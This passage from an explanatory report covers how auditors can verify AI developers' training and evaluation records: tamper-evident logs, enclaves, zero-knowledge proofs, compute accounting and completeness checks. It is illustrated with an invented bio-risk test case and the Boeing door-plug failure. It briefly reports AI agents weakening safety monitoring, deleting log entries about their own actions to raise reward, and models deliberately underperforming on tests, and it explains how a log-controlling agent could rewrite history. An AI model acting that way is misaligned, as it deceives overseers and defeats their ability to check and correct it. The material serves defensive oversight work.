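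After such a deletion, the operator can no longer produce proofs for the roots it published within the deleted stretch, so auditors have to finish checking those roots beforehand. The method also lets whoever sets the labels decide which records can be deleted. In the invented case, the software should automatically label every dangerous-capability test "must keep" so that the evaluation team doesn't make that choice.

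### Rules for auditors and brokers

Some professions protect their records mainly with rules and penalties. Accountants who audit companies listed in the United States must follow *AS 1215*, a documentation standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days they may not delete anything, and any document they add must have a date, the preparer's name and a reason.

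Under such a rule, the file on the invented release would close on 14 April. The repeat test, due by 19 April, would go in as a dated addition. The 62% score and the safety lead's email would have to stay, since the standard requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions and to document disagreements within the team. If the file lacked evidence that the evaluation team had done some of its work, a spoken explanation alone would not be enough.

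The limit was recently reduced from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). Under the old limit, the file in the invented case would have stayed open until 15 May. Even 14 days is much longer than the hour between hashes, and the rule doesn't reveal what someone changed before the deadline.

For many years, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission required stockbrokers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, brokers have been able to choose instead a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that the original can be recreated. The security of the older option depends on the equipment. Some write-once products enforce the restriction through software on ordinary disks, and an insider with full access rights and physical access to the disks may get around it.

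Developers need retention rules as well as hashes. If someone deletes the record of the 9 March test, a lodged hash shows that the log has changed but can't restore the record. A retention rule makes the deletion an offence, whatever the record contained. A second copy in outside storage would preserve the evidence.

### Control of keys and storage

None of these methods works if the people whose decisions are logged control every part of the log. An evaluation team that runs the log server can change a score before anyone deposits a hash, and a manager with the team's private key can sign entries as the team. A developer should therefore divide control of the log among different people.

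| Part of the system | Who should control it | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Software that creates entries | An infrastructure team, with a second person approving every change | The evaluation team switches logging off before a test |
| Private keys for signatures | Security staff, using hardware that signs but never releases the key | Someone signs a false approval in a colleague's name |
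| Log storage | A separate group, using a system that accepts new entries but no edits | An engineer deletes or rewrites old entries |
| Lodged roots and a backup copy | Organisations outside the company | The company's leadership rebuilds the whole log |

AI agents need the same separation. An agent that writes code or runs tests often works with an engineer's access rights, so it can change whatever the engineer can. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent's account should be able to add entries about its work, but not to edit the log, read the signing keys or change the logging software.

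Access rights may not be enough against a capable model, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 showed. Once the developer has sent a hash of the log outside the company, detecting changes to the entries it covers no longer depends on access rights. If the developer sends one every hour, an agent that takes over the log can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of its history, although it can also falsify everything the log records from then on.

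## Checking that training and evaluation records are true

A hash held by an outsider can reveal later changes to the hypothetical developer's log, but not an entry that was false when it was written. To find out whether the evaluation team ran the second biological-weapons test on the final checkpoint, someone has to compare the record with the computation it describes.

A test result can be simple to check. An auditor with access to the model loads the checkpoint with hash 7c1e…, asks the same 200 questions with the second set of prompts and counts the correct answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the count may differ by a few questions even if the record is true, but a score ten points away from the recorded 57% would need an explanation.

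Training is much harder to check, because repeating a whole run costs about as much as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

### Rerunning a random sample

An auditor can instead rerun a few randomly chosen segments, where a segment is the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next:

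1. The developer commits to its data, code, settings and checkpoints by lodging their hashes with an outsider.
2. The auditor picks segments at random.
3. For each one, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint and the data, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
4. The auditor repeats the training for that segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The developer has to commit before it learns which segments the auditor will pick. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for those segments alone.

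Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is then honest with probability 1 − f, and k independent choices are all honest with probability (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. The auditor therefore catches at least one false segment with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If 1% of the segments are false, an auditor who randomly samples 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. For the same chance, the auditor needs only 29 samples if 10% are false, but nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are.

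The number of samples an auditor needs does not depend on the length of the run, but the computation needed to check them depends on how finely the developer has divided the run. The K2 team saved 360 checkpoints. If four of its segments were false, an auditor would have to repeat about half the training to have a 95% chance of finding one. With 100,000 segments, 300 samples would be 0.3% of the training, but the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints. For a model of K2's size, each full checkpoint would take about 650 gigabytes, so storing them all at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $1.3 million a month. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a topic for future research, that the developer could repeat a chosen segment itself and save more closely spaced checkpoints, until the pieces are small enough for the auditor to rerun.

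Random sampling is also poor at finding a falsehood confined to one part of a training run. If a developer trained on undeclared pathogen research in one segment out of 100,000, an auditor who checked 300 segments at random would have a 0.3% chance of picking that one. The method is better suited to claims about a whole run, such as the total computing power or the bulk of the data.

### Linking the record to the chips

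A successful rerun shows that a record is consistent, but a developer might present a consistent record of a different training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes linking the record to the chips that did the training, so that governments can check on companies or on each other.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Under Shavit's proposal, software built into the chips would copy these weights at random moments and log a hash of each copy. The developer would keep a training transcript of the settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. For each logged hash that inspectors found, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to exactly the weights that were hashed. A transcript of an unrelated run would almost certainly fail, because the weights can take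 an enormous number of possible values. The logs could also help inspectors look for runs that the developer never recorded.

To protect trade secrets, the developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript. Both sides would then run the checks on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips with no connection to the outside world, and only the verdict would leave it.

Shavit's paper presents a design and calculations for a system he did not build. The central problem remained unsolved, because nobody had a method for checking transcripts that was both efficient and provably secure. Researchers had already found forgeries that passed earlier schemes of this kind, known as proof of learning.

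### Proof of training data

Later in 2023, Shavit and his co-authors tested cheaper checks that an auditor could apply to every segment. They rely on memorisation. Just after a language model has trained on a text, it predicts that text better than similar texts it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The researchers measure it for a text d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

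If the developer claims to have used certain texts just before the seventh checkpoint, M should jump at that checkpoint. The auditor only has to run the model on the texts, which takes less compute than training on them. Choi and colleagues estimate that, with a sample of 1% of the texts, their new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

The experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters (weights), and published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, up to a size of one billion parameters. GPT-2 was trained for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of frontier developers.

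The researchers then simulated two kinds of false record. In one, the developer had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment. The memorisation test distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training, though the auditor would still have to rerun the segment to confirm it.

In the other simulation, the developer trained on extra data that it did not declare. The memorisation test missed this, because an auditor can't test texts they don't know about. But when the researchers added 5% of computer code to a single segment, the weights moved unusually far in that segment. An auditor could use this to choose which segment to rerun, and a rerun did expose the difference. The researchers concede that a modest addition in a few segments could still escape detection. This is a problem for an auditor of the invented developer, who would want to find even a small collection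 of dangerous biological data.

Another safeguard makes it harder to invent a dataset after training. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single text would therefore change the entire order, and the checkpoints would no longer match the dataset.

This safeguard works only if the data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use heavily, a model learns from attempts at tasks that it makes during training, so the method cannot cover that part of the run. The auditor also needs access to the developer's data and weights, and chips that can repeat the training closely enough.

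### Why honest reruns differ

Even an honest rerun rarely reproduces the same weights, because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train their models, split long sums among thousands of small units. Different types of GPU split them differently, so they add the same numbers in a different order.

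Over thousands of training steps, these tiny differences grow. Two runs done honestly can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but answer particular questions differently, and their hashes won't match. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a rerun if its weights are close enough to the recorded ones, which means they have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to match the developer's results exactly. The developer computes each layer of the model with 64-bit numbers, then rounds the result to 32 bits. This removes most of the differences between chips, but occasionally a value is so close to halfway between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down. The developer logs which way it rounded these values,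 and the auditor rounds them the same way.

The researchers got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's rerun took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the rounding log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model's weights. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged choices in an average step, so better predictions of which ones matter could make the log far smaller.

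When a rerun can reproduce training exactly, the two sides can settle disputes by comparing hashes. Each builds a Merkle tree from its checkpoint hashes. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to rerun only the training segment that ends at that checkpoint, and can also tell whether the auditor's accusation was false.

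This scheme still requires the auditor to repeat the whole training run before any dispute begins. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many computers to future work, and every frontier run uses many computers.

### Tests inside protected hardware

All these methods give an outsider the developer's secrets. With tests, an auditor may also want to keep the questions secret from the developer, because if they leak into the training data, the next model's score will mean little.

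An enclave can keep both the developer's and the auditor's files secret during a test. It is a protected part of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads and signs the hashes with a secret key from the manufacturer, a process called hardware attestation. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the program they agreed on before sending their encrypted files. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

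In the invented case, an attestation for the second test could tie the 57% score to the final checkpoint, the 200 questions and the second set of prompts. If the evaluation team had used a weaker checkpoint, the hash in the attestation would differ.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud servers and ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The prototype's enclaves ran on ordinary processors, not GPUs, and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter.

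| | Enclave | Ordinary processor without an enclave | GPU, less compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At 1.84 tokens per second, 200 answers of 16,000 tokens each would take about 20 days. The 7.5-percentage-point difference in scores is a more serious problem. It came partly from the compression, and it is larger than the gap between the two biological-weapons tests. A developer could get a genuine attestation that a compressed copy scored below 60%, and then release a full version that would score above 60%. The attestation must therefore name the exact version customers will get.

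A trial in November 2026 made these speeds and costs largely out of date. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The questions came from the private part of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, marked the answers. The resulting paper, *Double Blind Evals*, reports a computing overhead of less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia, not the trial. The researchers found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacles.

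The guarantee depends on the chip maker and the cloud provider not colluding. In this trial, Google developed the model, owned the cloud, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also knowingly accepted that some of Google's code for running the model remained closed to inspection. The trial is good evidence that a company and an auditor can keep secrets from each other, but it would be less reassuring to someone who suspected Google itself.

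An enclave in a developer's own data centre would raise further doubts because, as Shavit notes, someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. He would have inspectors look for signs of tampering. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several vendors, so that readers can choose which vendor to trust. But then a flaw in any vendor's hardware could expose the model or the test questions.

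Model size is another limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that protected GPUs were suitable for limited checks on a single chip but not for attesting a whole frontier training run, because they did not support work across several GPUs. Trask and colleagues also used only one GPU, and they name large GPU clusters as their next step.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker or the cloud provider. The developer commits to the model's weights, runs the model, and produces a file proving that those weights gave a particular output for a particular prompt. In a zero-knowledge proof, the file reveals nothing else about the weights.

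To create the proof, software rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers, and the developer commits to every intermediate value. Checking the equations one by one would take as long as running the model again, so the software combines them into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if there are far more points to choose from, a false calculation will almost certainly fail the test.

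Creating such proofs used to be very slow. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proved test results for several kinds of small model. The largest language model had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took about 46 minutes. At that rate, a test of 200 questions with one-token answers would have taken more than six days. Checking each proof took less than three seconds.

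Since then, researchers have made proofs practical for much larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On one GPU, a proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, and one for 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. At these rates, proving 200 answers of just under 16,000 tokens each would take about 22 hours and cost roughly $55. The proofs would take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answers, but their cost would be trivial next to that of training a frontier model.

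However, Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. He calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so he intends the system for open models. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It has proved outputs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only the last token of a stretch, so covering a long answer would take many proofs or a looser optional check.

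Both systems prove the output of a slightly altered model, because they replace the usual rounded decimals with whole numbers. In Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. On two related models, scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals' scores. That is small for most purposes, but it could move a model's score across a 60% limit.

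Other researchers save time by proving only a random sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older full proof took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while committing to the whole calculation and opening a sample took milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a similar layer-by-layer approach for a model with 70 billion parameters, although that result comes from a single run. Like other forms of sampling, these methods can miss falsified parts. If a developer falsified one of 80 layers and the proof covered eight at random, the checker would have a 10% chance of noticing.

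### Proofs about training

Proofs of training lag far behind, because every step includes calculating how to adjust each weight as well as running the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves a whole training run step by step. On an image model with 10 million parameters, proving each step took 22 minutes with a batch of 16 images. The final proof is only 1.36 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the run was. But at 22 minutes per step, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run would take about nine months to prove, even if each step were no harder to prove than the image model's.

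Fine-tuning is easier to verify if the developer trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step for this method, so proving 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days. Such proofs could help check safety training that a developer adds to a finished model, but they would not cover the original training.

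Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well the finished checkpoint of a large language model performs, because they consider it impractical to prove every training step with current techniques. The auditor chooses a measure, and the developer then commits to the checkpoint. The auditor chooses the test material only after this commitment, so the developer can't adapt the model to it. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, although these times cover only the main operations.

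This approach would suit the invented case, because an auditor could use new biological questions and get a score that the developer could not have prepared for or fabricated. But it would not reveal what data the developer had trained on.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What a successful check shows | Cost | Largest model shown | Who or what readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation test, plus reruns of some segments | The declared data led, at least roughly, to the checkpoints | 1.3% of training, plus the reruns | 1 billion parameters for the memorisation test | An auditor who sees the data and weights |
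| Full rerun with logged rounding | The declared data and settings led to exactly these weights | 1.3 to 1.7 times the usual training time | 117 million parameters | An auditor who sees the data and weights |
| Test in an enclave | This program, model and set of questions gave this result | Less than 5% extra computing, according to Nvidia | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size not public) | The chip maker, the cloud provider and any uninspected code |
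| Proof of output that does not hide the weights | The committed model gave this output | 41 to 50 times the computing time | 32 billion parameters | Cryptography and the checking software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of output | The same, without revealing the weights | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | 401 billion parameters | Cryptography and the checking software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every step followed the declared method and data | 22 minutes per step | 10 million parameters | Cryptography and the checking software |

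A developer could already use an enclave or a proof to support many of its test results, though not yet for its largest models. To check training, an auditor still has to rely on partial reruns and access to secret material. These gaps are partly why Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits at the two highest AI Assurance Levels were not yet feasible.

### The choice of test and the reason for it

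Suppose the invented developer attached a perfect proof to each of its two test entries. An auditor would know that the final checkpoint scored 62% with the first prompts and 57% with the second. The proofs would not show which prompts measured danger better, whether the 200 questions covered the hardest steps in making a weapon, or whether 60% was a sensible limit. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model deliberately answers badly on a test, a proof will confirm the low score without showing that the model could have done better.

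These methods also cannot establish why the team changed the prompts. Even if the first prompts did give some answers away, the team might have known this beforehand and might have ignored it if the first score had been 55%. To find out, the auditor would have to read messages from the days between the tests and interview the people who ran them. The auditor would also need messages and interviews to check the records of the safety lead's objection and the executive's risk acceptance, because neither involves a computation that anyone could repeat.

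## Finding what was left out

If the evaluation team in the invented case had left its 9 March test out of the log, an auditor could still verify the score and hash of the 16 March test without noticing the omission. Theodoro (2026) explains in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap in a hash chain.

Financial auditors check separately for occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether every event was recorded). Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows this distinction and proves that nobody can determine from an organisation's own log whether the log is complete. The proof compares two possible histories. In the invented case, the team ran one test and logged it in the first history, and ran two but logged only one in the second. The log is identical in both, so a reader can't tell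 which happened. Signatures don't help, because the team signs the same entries either way.

An auditor needs a record written by someone other than the party being audited. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's own software kept. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. One unlogged test shows that a log is incomplete, but an auditor can confirm that it is complete only with outside records that would have revealed any missing test.

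Omissions are often accidental, for example when logging software crashes. AI agents can also cause them. Theodoro cites agents that deleted log entries about their own actions when asked to, and did so without being asked when deleting the entries raised their reward.

### Adding up the computing hours

Training and testing AI models takes time on accelerators, which are expensive specialised chips, and someone usually records that time for billing. Suppose a developer has 10,000 accelerators and an auditor checks one 30-day month.

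| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Available time (10,000 × 30 × 24) | 7.2 million accelerator-hours |
| Time that logged runs explain | 6.5 million |
| Unexplained time | 0.7 million |
| Operations possible in that time, at 4×10<sup>14</sup> per second on each accelerator | About 10<sup>24</sup> |

That is ten times the computation in the Marin project's preregistered run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so a substantial training run could have taken place in the missing hours. There could also be an ordinary explanation, such as idle or broken chips, which the auditor can check against repair tickets and electricity use.

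Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this method compute accounting. They ask how states could check each other's large AI projects. An inspector would have to confirm that declared work was what the developer said it was, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Compute accounting belongs mainly to the sensor layer, and is attractive because it can support a negative claim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a developer can show it has not trained a model above some size by accounting for the whole capacity of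 its data centres.

The totals rarely match exactly. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer might therefore honestly declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5×10<sup>25</sup>. Counting hours instead of operations avoids this mismatch, but a developer could then overstate how long a run took and use the spare hours for something else. Baker and colleagues would therefore check whether declared work looks unnecessarily slow, which is hard to judge because the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software.

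An unlogged evaluation that used 500 accelerator-hours would make up 0.007% of the month's total. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. One per cent of this month's hours is 72,000, enough for 144 such evaluations. The 9 March test was probably even smaller. If eight accelerators together produced 1,000 tokens per second, 200 answers of 16,000 tokens each would take under an hour, or about seven accelerator-hours.

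Computing totals can also match when the work is mislabelled. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that claims to spend 80% of its computing on inference while using the entire data centre to train a model. Sensors may help detect this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used measurements taken outside the chip to track the current flowing into one GPU, and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained undeclared training. But a biological-weapons test is also inference, so such a sensor might not distinguish it from the declared work.

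### Matching individual jobs

A small test is easier to find by checking jobs one at a time. Several of the hypothetical developer's systems would probably have recorded the 9 March test as part of their normal operation.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks | Infrastructure team | The evaluation team ran a job that day |
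| Access log for stored models | Security staff | Someone loaded the checkpoint with hash 7c1e… |
| Access log for test questions | Staff who store the questions | Someone opened the 200 questions |
| Bills for rented chips or human graders | Another company | The developer paid for work that matches no logged test |

Zhao recommends comparing records of computing jobs with the log in both directions. A job missing from the log suggests an omission, and a log entry with no matching job suggests a fabrication. Auditors need access to the job records to do this, and Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see, among other things, information on how a company allocates its computing power.

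A mismatch may be hard to interpret. In Zhao's invented example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an AI agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. People can use the same account, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth. A shared job number on every record would make matching easier. The scheduler's record would contain no score, so the auditor would know that something happened on 9 March but would still have to ask what it was.

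If two lists of tests are both incomplete, their overlap gives an estimate of how many tests are missing from both. Suppose the audit trail lists 40 tests, the surviving scheduler records list 30, and 24 appear in both. The scheduler records therefore contain 60% of the tests in the trail. If they also contain 60% of all tests, there were 50 tests in total. The two lists together contain only 46, so about four tests are in neither.

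Theodoro tried a version of this method, known as capture-recapture, on AI agents' actions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The true number of actions fell within the 95% interval in 269 of 277 runs. The method fails when the same events tend to be missing from every list, as happens when someone carefully hides a test. In one of Theodoro's simulations, logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the remaining record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the error wasn't visible in the result. Such an estimate could reveal faulty logging, but it isn't reliable against deliberate concealment.

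### Numbered entries and registered plans

Numbering the tests is a safeguard that takes less work. If the testing software issues a number when each test starts, leaving out BIO-001 creates a visible gap before BIO-002. But if the evaluation team assigns numbers when it files its results, it can leave out the first test and call the test of 16 March BIO-001. The software should also require a closing entry for every number, including tests that crashed. Otherwise the team could explain any gap by saying that the run failed. Missing numbers at the end of a log leave no gap, so the auditor also needs the latest number from a source outside the log, just as detecting a truncated log requires a lodged hash.

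A counter can reveal missing records only for events it numbered. In Theodoro's simulations, a range estimated from gaps in the numbering contained the true count 94% of the time when records went missing one by one, but only 0.2% of the time when a twentieth of the actions bypassed the system that issued the numbers.

An auditor can use a registered evaluation plan to identify missing results. In the invented case, the plan of 6 March specified one run with the original prompts. If the team had sent that plan to an auditor before testing, a file with only the test of 16 March would not match it, and the auditor would ask for the missing result. If the team said it never did that run, the auditor could check that specific claim against the scheduler's records.

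Theodoro's own study, for example, had a registered plan of 300 runs in the main condition, but 23 failed integrity checks, leaving the 277 above. Those 277 alone give a success rate of 97%. A reader who knows the plan can also count the 23 as failures, which lowers the rate to 90%, and at that rate the study no longer clearly meets its own target.

Registration doesn't cover tests that nobody planned. A team could also run a test privately, see the score, and then register a plan to suit it. A safety framework can reduce this freedom by specifying which tests must happen and when. If the invented developer's framework had required a biological-weapons test before any internal use, an auditor could have noticed on 4 March that no such test existed.

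### Systems that refuse to run

Gating prevents work from starting without the required log entry. Before the developer's serving software loads a model to answer users, it could compute the checkpoint's hash and look for a current approval or risk acceptance with the same hash. On 31 March, it would have found the executive's risk acceptance and loaded the model. A similar gate on internal use would have prevented the engineers from starting to use the model on 4 March, because nobody had recorded a decision to let them.

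Neither gate would catch the missing test, because a valid approval can rest on incomplete evidence. To catch it, the developer could encrypt the 200 questions and have a separate server release them only after logging the tester, the checkpoint and the time. The entry for 9 March would then exist before the score did. The team could still bypass this gate by keeping an unencrypted copy, so the developer would have to run the tests somewhere nobody could copy the questions.

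Training systems could likewise block large runs from starting without a matching approval. Baker and colleagues discuss a stronger version, in which the chips themselves block work that breaks the rules. For example, the chips might slow down unless an outside inspector regularly confirmed compliance. This would be much harder to bypass than a check in the developer's own software, but chips' security features have a poor record. If these features proved flawed, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whoever could block the chips could also abuse that power, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any block.

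Any gate needs an emergency override. Suppose attackers find a way past the released model's filter on a Sunday, and engineers want to switch to an older model whose approval has expired. A strict gate would block the switch and leave the more dangerous version running. An override could require two named people and a written reason, expire after 24 hours, and send a log entry outside the company before the switch takes effect. Someone who was not involved would review it on Monday. If staff use overrides every week, the normal process may be too slow, or they may have stopped treating overrides as exceptional.

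### The missing record at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an exit the airline doesn't use. According to the US accident investigators' final report, NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have held the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

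Boeing staff had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that a supplier could replace faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection. Nobody created one. On 19 September, someone closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it. On 20 September, an inspector gave the final sign-off for the rivet work, which allowed workers to cover the area with insulation. Every step on file had a signature, and she later told investigators that the sign-off involved only confirming this, not looking at the aircraft.

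The gap came to light only after the accident. Investigators then reconstructed the opening of the plug from records that Boeing kept for other reasons. The rivet repair had its own paperwork. In a tracker that staff used to chase delayed work, an entry from the morning of 18 September read "door is being opened by mechanic", and badge logs showed who had entered the work area. Good Morning America also describes photographs from Boeing that show the closed plug with bolts missing in three visible places.

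These records still did not show who had opened the plug. None of the staff who gave interviews or statements said they knew, and the door team's manager had no independent memory of asking for it to be opened.

Boeing could have discovered earlier that a record was missing by checking its repair orders against its removal records. Workers couldn't reach those rivets without opening the plug, so the repair order should have had a matching removal record. The NTSB counted 62 documented openings or removals of such plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018, but that count excludes any that nobody documented.

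There had been many warnings about removal records in general. Boeing substantially revised its instruction on them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and 16 regulatory compliance issues from 2018 to 2023 involved it. Employees had also reported problems. The instruction was more than 50 pages long and contained more about when staff didn't need a record than about when they did. The NTSB observed that people who find a tool cumbersome tend to do whatever takes the least effort. If an AI developer's logging system takes an hour to fill in, the developer can expect its researchers to test models outside that system.

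Boeing has since worked on a redesign that physically prevents workers from fitting the cabin's side panels unless new devices that hold the plug in place are engaged. It was still trying to get the redesign certified in May 2025.

### Interviews and protected reports

Staff sometimes know about events that left no trace in any system. An auditor of the invented developer could interview the testers separately and ask each how often they had run the biological-weapons test, and with which prompts. If one remembers a result over 60%, the auditor knows what to look for. Staff who intend to hide something may struggle to keep their stories consistent. But the interviews at Boeing show that a whole team may be unable or unwilling to explain a missing record.

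Protected reports let employees volunteer information without waiting to be asked the right question. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. This would be very effective in the invented case, because the safety lead objected over the 62% and would notice at once if the auditor's file contained only the 57%.

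To protect people who report, Baker and colleagues would have all employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last equally long, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Rewards can also help, provided the inspectors pay only for allegations they can confirm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

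How well this works depends on how many people know. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and keeping them all quiet about a secret training run would be difficult. But a single test may involve only a few colleagues who like and depend on each other. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation will leave fewer human witnesses. If an AI agent had run the 9 March test overnight and filed only a summary, perhaps no employee would have seen the score.

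### Surprise samples and unrecorded messages

An auditor who checks entries from a log learns only about tests that somebody logged. To test completeness, the auditor has to sample from another source, such as the scheduler's list of jobs, and look for each sampled job in the log. If the list has 400 jobs and one is an unlogged test, a random sample of 40 has a 10% chance of including it. A program could compare all 400, so sampling is more useful for material that people have to read, such as messages. The auditor should also take samples without warning, so that nobody has time to tidy up the records first.

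Samples of this kind exposed one of the largest known gaps in business records. US financial firms must keep their staff's business messages, but many employees discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones. Even a flawless archive of a firm's official channels would have missed these conversations. PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges 16 Firms With Failing to Preserve Electronic Communications* reports that the firms cooperated with the SEC's investigation by collecting messages from the personal devices of a sample of staff. In many instances, nearly everyone sampled had used unapproved channels, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2023).

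ThinkAdvisor (2022) counted $2.01 billion in penalties by September 2022: $1.1 billion in the SEC's cases against 16 firms, $710 million imposed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, and an earlier $200 million against JPMorgan. By August 2023, the SEC had brought 30 cases and ordered over $1.5 billion in penalties, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). A year later, 26 more firms agreed to pay a total of $392.75 million, according to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024). Supervisors and senior managers were among those who had broken the rules. Three of the 26 firms had reported themselves and paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million each, while the largest penalties were $50 million.

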